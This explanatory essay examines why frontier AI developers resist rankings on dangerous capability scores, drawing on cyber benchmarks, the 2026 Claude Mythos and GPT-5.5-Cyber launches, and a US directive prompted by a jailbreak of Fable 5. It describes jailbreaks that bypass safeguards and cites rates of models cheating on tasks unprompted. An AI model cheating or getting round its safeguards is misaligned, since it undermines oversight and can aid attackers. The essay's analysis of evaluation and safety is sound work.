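# Why frontier AI developers resist being ranked on dangerous capability scores

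## What a dangerous capability score measures and who reads it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Before they release a model, many of them check whether it could cause severe harm or help a person cause it, such as by attacking critical computer networks or making a biological weapon. This check is called a dangerous capability evaluation. Its result is a hazard score, and a higher score means a greater ability to cause harm. Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a report released with a new model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a model card or a model report). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that these reports had little consistency and often gave too little detail about how the developer had run a test, so they proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM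 (ChemBio)*.

A ranking of developers based on their system cards would use numbers that each company produced in its own way. Whether a developer has reason to resist such a ranking depends on what the numbers measure and who will read them.

### From a task to a percentage

Software security gives the plainest example, because a program either crashes or it does not. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that engineers had already found and repaired in 188 software projects, and makes each one a task. The model receives a short description of the flaw (median 24 words) and the program's source code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. It works through an agent, which is software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again.

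In one task, the description named the function that reads a certain kind of image file and stated that the fault appears when one block of the file is shorter than five bytes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 searched the code for that function, found a sample image and built a malformed file of the same type. The first version of the file had no effect, but the program crashed after the model added a single byte. A script marks each attempt, without a human judge, by running the file on the old version of the program and on the repaired one. The model passes only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not, since a crash in the repaired version would suggest a different flaw. GPT-4.1 passed 141 of the 1,507 tasks, a score of 9.4%.

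That figure depends as much on the test conditions as on the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the written description and left only the code, GPT-4.1's score fell to 3.5%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when allowed to reason at length, which moved it from behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to ahead of it. These scores are now out of date, but a swing that large would reorder most rankings. Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and training to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks just like inability. OpenAI's o4-mini did badly on CyberGym, and the researchers found that it often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation.

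Scores can also be too high if a model saw the answers during training. Wang and colleagues checked for this in four models by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, and found no significant difference. Scores that are too low seem more common, so it is safer to read a dangerous capability score as a minimum. Grey and Segerie (2025) concluded in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks, such as CyberGym) often fail to establish a true upper bound on what a model can do.

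At the top of the scale, tests can saturate, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. This can happen fast. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, came out in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A saturated test may still show that a model has an ability, but it can't show which model ranks first.

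### Capability, safeguards, behaviour and risk

A dangerous capability score measures only what a model is able to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from the model's propensity to use its abilities harmfully. For a publicly released model, a third factor is the strength of the safeguards that limit users' access to those abilities. The developer's overall judgement of risk draws on all three and on much else. People conflate these four things under the word "safety", and arguments about rankings go wrong as a result.

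Testers who want to measure a model's capability alone try to remove or bypass its safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes using test versions that seldom refuse requests, because the normal version hides abilities an attacker could reach with modest effort. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer that publishes only results with safeguards on makes its model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

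A safeguard score measures how well a model's protections hold against attempts to misuse it. For Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote more than 1,000 hostile prompts, each with a harmless counterpart. A model receives one score for giving harmful answers and another for refusing harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would look safe but be useless. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers models of the GPT-5 generation, found that some matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, while most had inadequate biological safeguards.

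A behaviour score counts how often a model acts badly unprompted, for example by cheating on a task. Gray Swan (2026), a security company with a public tracker of model hazards, tests this separately from misuse and safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither rate measures how much harm the model could do if it tried. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, simply by obeying a malicious user, and that a misaligned model isn't necessarily dangerous.

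The overall judgement of risk usually depends on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its developer has said it will add protections or restrict release. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Many thresholds are described in words, such as giving significant help to novices who want to build a biological weapon, so somebody has to decide whether a given percentage counts as significant help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reviews AI companies' safety practices, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

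How dangerous a score looks also depends on what it is compared with. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its model scored about the same as human experts, and no higher than other open models, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Some readers will find the first comparison alarming, while others will conclude from the second that the release adds little new danger. Success on paper does not necessarily carry over to the laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing the multi-stage task.

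### Why the higher score can be the lower risk

Take two invented models. With safeguards off, model A completes 80% of a set of dangerous tasks and model B completes 50%. With safeguards on, A lets through 1 misuse request in 100 and B lets through 60 in 100. If a user makes one attempt at a random task, and the safeguards fail equally often on easy and hard tasks, the chance of obtaining harmful help is

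- for A, 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8%
- for B, 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%.

A has the higher hazard score but, on these assumptions, poses far less risk. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a model can present acceptable risk because specific safeguards have made it safe. Real models also differ in how well they are protected. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold difference between leading models in the cost of breaking their safeguards.

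But the result depends heavily on the user making only one attempt. If the user can try 100 times, and each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past A's safeguards, they fail at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance of harmful help is then about 51% from A and about 50% from B. With more attempts, A becomes clearly the worse of the two. If a thief copies both models and removes the safeguards, only their hazard scores of 80 and 50 matter. A developer can therefore fairly answer a high hazard score by pointing to its safeguards, but that argument holds only while the safeguards work.

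### What a fair ranking requires

A ranking by dangerous capability score is fair only if evaluators test every model on the same tasks, in the same version of the test, with comparable elicitation and the same scoring. Safeguards must also be on for every model or off for every model.

Test names are a poor guide to whether two scores can be compared. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark of 920 flaws in which the agent must discover and repair a flaw as well as reproduce it, so its percentages cannot be compared with those from the original CyberGym. Even tests with the same name can differ. ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench task on faulty laboratory instructions, is multiple choice in the Code World Model report, but McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI rewrote it with open-ended questions for its o3 model to make it harder and more realistic. That change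 may well have improved the test, but it also made scores on the two versions impossible to compare.

Comparable elicitation is the hardest condition to meet, because it could mean identical settings for every model or the best settings for each. Identical settings put a model like o4-mini at a disadvantage because its default behavior conflicts with the agent software, while using the best settings favors whichever developer spends most on tuning. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with four different agents, the overall success rates were similar, but the agents solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best single result. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may implement and score benchmarks inconsistently. A developer that objects to a ranking on these grounds may have other motives, but the objection has merit.

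The value of first place depends on the kind of score. In a ranking by safeguard score, first place goes to the model that is hardest to misuse, which is flattering as long as the model still answers ordinary questions. In a ranking by behaviour score, it goes to the model that cheats or disobeys least, and probably no reader would hold that against the developer. In a ranking by hazard score, it goes to the model most able to cause harm, which is flattering as a sign of skill but damaging as a sign of danger.

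### The readers of a score

Customers are likely to take a high dangerous capability score as a sign that a model is strong in general. They have some reason to, since Shevlane and colleagues observe that dangerous capability results will often correlate with a model's overall capabilities. But the correlation is loose. Models specialised for ordinary software repair scored 2% or less on CyberGym despite strong results on the benchmark they had trained for. Customers also care about how a model behaves. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company hosting an open model itself wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in. Investors can make the same inference from a high score as customers, and can also use it to judge the developer's position against its competitors.

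Security teams and other defenders see a tool they could use. The agents in the CyberGym study found 34 previously unknown flaws, which the researchers reported to the software's maintainers. In its report on managing cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum says the same capabilities both strengthen defence and lower the barriers for attackers.

Regulators read a high score as a possible trigger for duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A careful regulator will also check whether the evaluation behind a high score is sound. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which came out of workshops at the European Commission's AI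 Office, calls for evaluations that are, among other things, sensitive to real changes in performance, specific to the risk in question and rigorous in their measurement.

Courts would examine the score after some harm had occurred, probably as evidence of what the developer knew. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its drug Vioxx. Both cases involve misleading safety evidence, so they are more relevant to a score that a developer hid than to one it published.

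Developers can use dangerous capability scores to see where they stand against rivals. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, worried that a developer that saw it was falling behind might sacrifice safety to catch up. They suggested that developers reporting to one another put more emphasis on alignment results and, for dangerous capabilities, report only that a model has crossed a high threshold. This safety argument for withholding detailed scores predates most of the commercial rivalry over them.

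A developer cannot easily write for one of these audiences without the others reading it too. In the opening paragraph of its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI claims state-of-the-art performance, then says it is committed to mitigating its models' risks because they push the frontier. Low scores used to make it easier to address all the audiences at once. Around the start of 2025, Transformer wrote that companies had justified releases by pointing out that their models could not do dangerous things, and that this argument was becoming harder to make as models improved.

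The claim to test is that developers resist being ranked on dangerous capability because buyers and investors would take the highest score to mean the strongest product, while regulators and courts would take it to mean the greatest hazard. If that is the reason, developers should most strongly resist rankings by hazard score. They should resist rankings by safeguards or behaviour much less, at least if they expect to do well in them.

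## How a high hazard score works as advertising

In their 2026 product announcements, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised how well their models could attack software, and each claimed first place, so developers don't simply dislike hazard scores. OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 when it released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages, saying that people might misuse the full version.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

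On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plans to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Exploiting a flaw means using it to do something the software should forbid, such as running an attacker's code. Within a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

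Anthropic described a few of the flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times. The model also linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

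The same day, the company's researchers published their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put the model in an isolated computing environment with a program's source code and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses and wrote a report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The researchers also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. A customer could take that as a reason to buy the model, but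 an untrained attacker could presumably use it the same way.

Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs and wanted defenders to start repairing important systems before similar models became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later named the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for withholding it. They had been most concerned that it could build partial exploits and combine them into a complete attack.

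Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said participants would afterwards pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Those prices are five times what The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* lists for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest general model before June.

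Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was a product launch as well as a warning. It included partners' testimonials and charts of ordinary coding benchmarks. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first one the company had issued without making the model commercially available.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners. A US government order soon interrupted access to both. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. The Mythos name, which in April had belonged to a model too dangerous to release, by June described a grade of product that cost twice as much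 as Opus 4.8.

### Developers rank themselves

At the June launch, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model receives the repair and a version of V8 that still contains the flaw, and must write an exploit. Scripts then check how many of 16 steps it completed, from reaching the flaw to running any code an attacker chooses.

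Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models reports ExploitBench scores of 78% for Mythos 5, 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8. The 78% is the average share of steps Mythos 5 completed across 41 flaws, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. It also seems to count a step as completed if the model managed it in any of three attempts, because the average for a single attempt was lower, at 10.75 of 16 steps, or 67%. Even in runs without prompts to keep trying, Mythos 5 managed to run arbitrary code on more than half of the flaws.

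Thirteen days after that launch, OpenAI claimed the lead on a different test, CyberGym. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports a record score of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders that refuses fewer security requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reproduces the comparison table, which puts Mythos 5 at 83.8%, the same figure as in Anthropic's system card. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoting the model's "state of the art performance on CyberGym".

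OpenAI's lead of 1.8 percentage points amounts to about 27 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, each of which asks the model to reproduce a known flaw. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.856 × 0.144 + 0.838 × 0.162) / 1,507] ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points,

so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Both models attempted the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison might settle the order more precisely, but the two percentages alone cannot.

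The test also leaves little room for higher scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the tasks, or roughly 75, have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. That is nearly three times OpenAI's lead. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 produced some crash in 99.4% of tasks, so in most of the tasks it failed, it triggered something other than the intended flaw. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. At this level, a higher score may partly reflect a better guess about what the test requires.

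The developers' own figures show how much the choice of test matters:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40% |

On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 is two points behind Mythos 5 and ahead of Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, it scores less than half as high as Mythos 5 and falls behind Opus 4.8. A customer who saw only the CyberGym results would think the two companies were almost level.

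The contest continued with later models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, which presents GPT-5.6-Cyber, includes ExploitBench results. By November 2026, Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, listed prices alongside hazard scores. It reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61% on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish. According to a footnote, the two labs' scores come from different tasks. A customer can't tell from the page how much of the 15-point gap comes from that difference, though it may matter less than it seems, since Epoch AI had confirmed with Irregular, the company behind the test, that earlier scores from different labs were comparable.

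In all these cases, a developer ranked itself on offensive skill and promoted the result to customers. So developers accept hazard rankings, at least when they choose the test and come first.

### Why cyber scores sell

Attacking and defending software take much the same skill. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Customers therefore have some reason to read a high cyber score as a sign of good programming.

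The connection is more direct for security teams, because part of their job is to attack their own employer's systems. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's launch partners, claimed that frontier models did a year's worth of this testing in under three weeks. Customers can also check the results easily, because a program that crashes on a given input will normally crash again when they try the same input.

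Carlini and colleagues compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they later became a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to follow the same course eventually, though they concede that attackers could gain more in the short term if developers release them carelessly. With this argument, a developer can sell a model's skill at finding bugs and warn about it without contradicting itself.

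Still, the advertised tests cover only part of what a defender needs. OpenAI wrote in its June announcement that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, and that a report on its own protects nobody. Yet the first score it gave was for CyberGym, which does not require the model to fix anything. Of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, only one, from Microsoft, focuses explicitly on defence. In Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, judges an earlier preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber by its usefulness in proposing repairs, running tests and interpreting failures, which he says matters more than gains on benchmarks.

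Endor Labs, a security vendor, tested whether models could fix flaws in real code without breaking it. Fable 5 scored 59.8% for keeping the software working and only 19.0% for security. Fable 5 passes requests it classifies as cybersecurity work to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the result may not reflect the underlying model's ability to make repairs. But an ordinary customer would get the same result, and nobody could have predicted it from the launch figures for Mythos 5.

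Biology is harder to advertise in this way. In the system card, Anthropic sorts its biological tests by whether a user might build a known weapon or a new one. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new ones, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The text of Anthropic's launch post gives no score on the tests for known weapons. The post presents biology mainly through drug design, where staff worked about ten times faster on parts of the process and nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates.

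One biology test appears in both documents. The model has to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Viruses of this type are used to deliver gene therapies. The system card lists the test under the threat of new weapons. Anthropic's launch post presented the result as promising for gene therapy and, in the same passage, as a sign that the model could help someone design a dangerous virus.

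A drug company can judge a model by a protein-design test and has no use for a weapons score, so the developer can advertise the useful results and leave most of the alarming ones in the system card. Anthropic's November sales page, for example, advertises a protein-design score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Useful and dangerous skills are much harder to separate in cybersecurity, because the exploit that demonstrates a flaw to the software's owner is the same one an attacker would use.

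The worry about automated AI research is that a model able to do AI researchers' work would speed up AI development so much that safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic devoted a long part of the system card to testing for this and concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of its human engineers. The text of the launch post omits those tests and promotes a related skill, software engineering. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took one day to complete a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

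Anthropic also has a reason not to sell automated AI research to the customers who would value it most. Its terms forbid them to build competing models with Claude, and Fable 5 has safeguards against work on training frontier models. A high score for this skill would mostly advertise a service that Anthropic refuses to provide. The score might still impress investors, since a company can use the skill internally. A single launch is also weak evidence of how the whole industry treats these scores.

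### The dispute over hype

Critics quickly suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to promote its product. *Mythos AI alarm bells*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Star, observed that awe at the company's technology is good for business and would make the company more attractive if it went public, as it was rumoured to be planning. David Sacks, who headed President Trump's council of technology advisers, accused Anthropic of "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, of the security startup Corridor, joked about the company's "marketing schtick". Altman also complained of fear-based marketing, though OpenAI's own June campaign relied on a score for skill at attacking software.

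These complaints are mostly about motive, and an announcement can be both accurate and self-serving. Some critics accepted that the danger was real. Sacks said the world had no choice but to take the cyber threat seriously, and Stamos acknowledged a real threat from AI hackers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticised Anthropic on more technical grounds for leaving out false-positive rates, which show how often the model reports a flaw that isn't real. A count of findings is hard to interpret without them. If a tool produces 1,000 reports and 900 are wrong, the people who maintain the software must work through nine useless reports for every good one.

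Carlini and colleagues gave a partial answer in their April post. They concentrated on memory errors, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it, because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They sent Firefox 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all were real. They had found no false positives in their FFmpeg work with Mythos Preview. Outside contractors also reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

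That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures agreement on severity, not the false-positive rate, and the contractors saw only reports that had already passed an initial check. Anthropic's estimate that it had thousands more serious flaws also depends on the unreviewed reports being as good as the 198. The confirmation of memory errors is much stronger evidence, but it applies only to that type of flaw.

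Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders could not check most of the claims at the time. Software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unrepaired flaws, the researchers instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm the text has not changed. This prevents the company from inventing a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show in advance that the finding is sound.

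Independent tests gave Anthropic some support. The UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up on earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But by May it had found GPT-5.5 nearly as good, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Epoch AI's review is more useful because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined the benchmarks it had collected into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). Some observers had considered the two models equal. Epoch AI attributed this to benchmarks that were almost saturated and to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received.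 It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation.

The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in model use during this period, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in an entire program.

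Results from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, also suggest that Mythos Preview was not a great leap. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools already, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false ones. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Even so, the curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploitation, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

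Overall, Epoch AI judged that the model's abilities were not "just hype", but that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. This is awkward for the marketing because finding flaws is the service Anthropic promised to defenders. The evidence of a leap is weaker there and strongest for writing exploits, the ability that made the model dangerous.

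### Customers and investors

There is plenty of evidence that organisations wanted these models. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in October 2026 it expanded its programme for security professionals into three levels of access. OpenAI sells its cyber models through security companies, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* includes an endorsement from a senior vice president at Cisco.

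None of this shows that the claims of danger attracted customers. The free credits make early take-up a poor measure of what organisations would have paid, and a security team would want an effective tool whether or not its developer called it dangerous. The Cisco executive praised the combination of advanced AI with his company's security expertise and did not mention how much harm the models could do. Isolating the effect of the warnings would require evidence such as customers' accounts of why they bought, or a comparison of sales of two equally capable models that their developers had described differently.

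Between April and June, Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its strongest model from most of its customers. This is some evidence that its concern was sincere, although the restriction also brought publicity. In April, the heads of America's biggest banks reportedly met the Federal Reserve chairman and the Treasury secretary to discuss the model.

The evidence that hazard scores influence investors is weaker still. Agence France-Presse linked the awe around Mythos to a rumoured stock market listing, which gives Anthropic a possible motive but does not show that any investor acted on a hazard score. An investor impressed by the Firefox result could have been interested in the programming skill behind it.

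## How a high hazard score brings regulation, restrictions and legal exposure

The cyber skills that Anthropic and OpenAI advertised in 2026 also took up staff and computing time and delayed launches. That summer, they may have contributed to Anthropic losing the use of its two strongest models for 19 days. Some burdens follow from a developer's own safety framework. Others come from governments or, after a disaster, could come from the courts. Resisting a ranking would only help with the burdens that depend on the score itself, which are fewer than one might expect.

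### What it costs to cross a threshold

Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not release a model it rates "High" in a risk area until it has put safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported in February. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had just become the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, the safeguards included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and setting up automated monitors that pass suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work. OpenAI expected this to affect very little of the traffic.

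In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

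At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they affect some customers much more than others. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a biologist loses most of the benefit of the new model, while a customer drafting contracts may never notice the filters. The safeguards therefore hurt the developer most with the customers who have the best use for the dangerous ability. Anthropic has tried to win some of them back by giving vetted users access to versions with fewer safeguards.

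Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that it could study attacks spread over many requests. It admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers".

The computing bill for testing a model's safeguards would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break its next model's safeguards. OpenAI counts these in hours of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, so 1,000 such chips would need about a month. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total is about $1.4 million.

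Delay probably hurts developers more. Anthropic kept this class of model from most customers for two months after it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI claimed the CyberGym record for GPT-5.5-Cyber 13 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. At that pace, a developer that holds a model back for a month may lose first place before launching it.

Developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they have an obvious reason to treat a borderline result as falling below it. But OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High cybersecurity level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, while saying in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. That counts against the simplest version of the claim that developers avoid high ratings, though the filters on that model were fairly light.

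### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

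The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

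The reported trigger was a jailbreak of Fable 5, a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards, not a score. The letter contained no details, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak. The company later explained that researchers at Amazon had found the technique. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

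On 12 June Anthropic replied that the capability shown was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the end of the month it had more detailed results from its own tests, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

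The boast of 9 June was about the overall capability of Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, while the defence of 12 June was about one demonstration with Fable 5. The two statements are compatible because a highly capable model can also produce results that weaker models could match.

Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. At launch, however, it had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

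Anthropic's boast may still have mattered indirectly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic had called the strongest in the world. An official would reasonably worry more about a hole in those safeguards than about the same hole in a weaker model's, even if the demonstration was trivial. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that "eventually a government takes you at your word" and blamed Anthropic's habit of describing its product as a munition.

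The directive may also have been politically motivated. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could do everything in Amazon's demonstration. Officials could have made that choice because they were worried about the model underneath Fable 5 or because they had a grudge against Anthropic.

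On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

To get there, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and staff to work beside the testers. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems depended on the two models and to prepare for controls on other developers' models.

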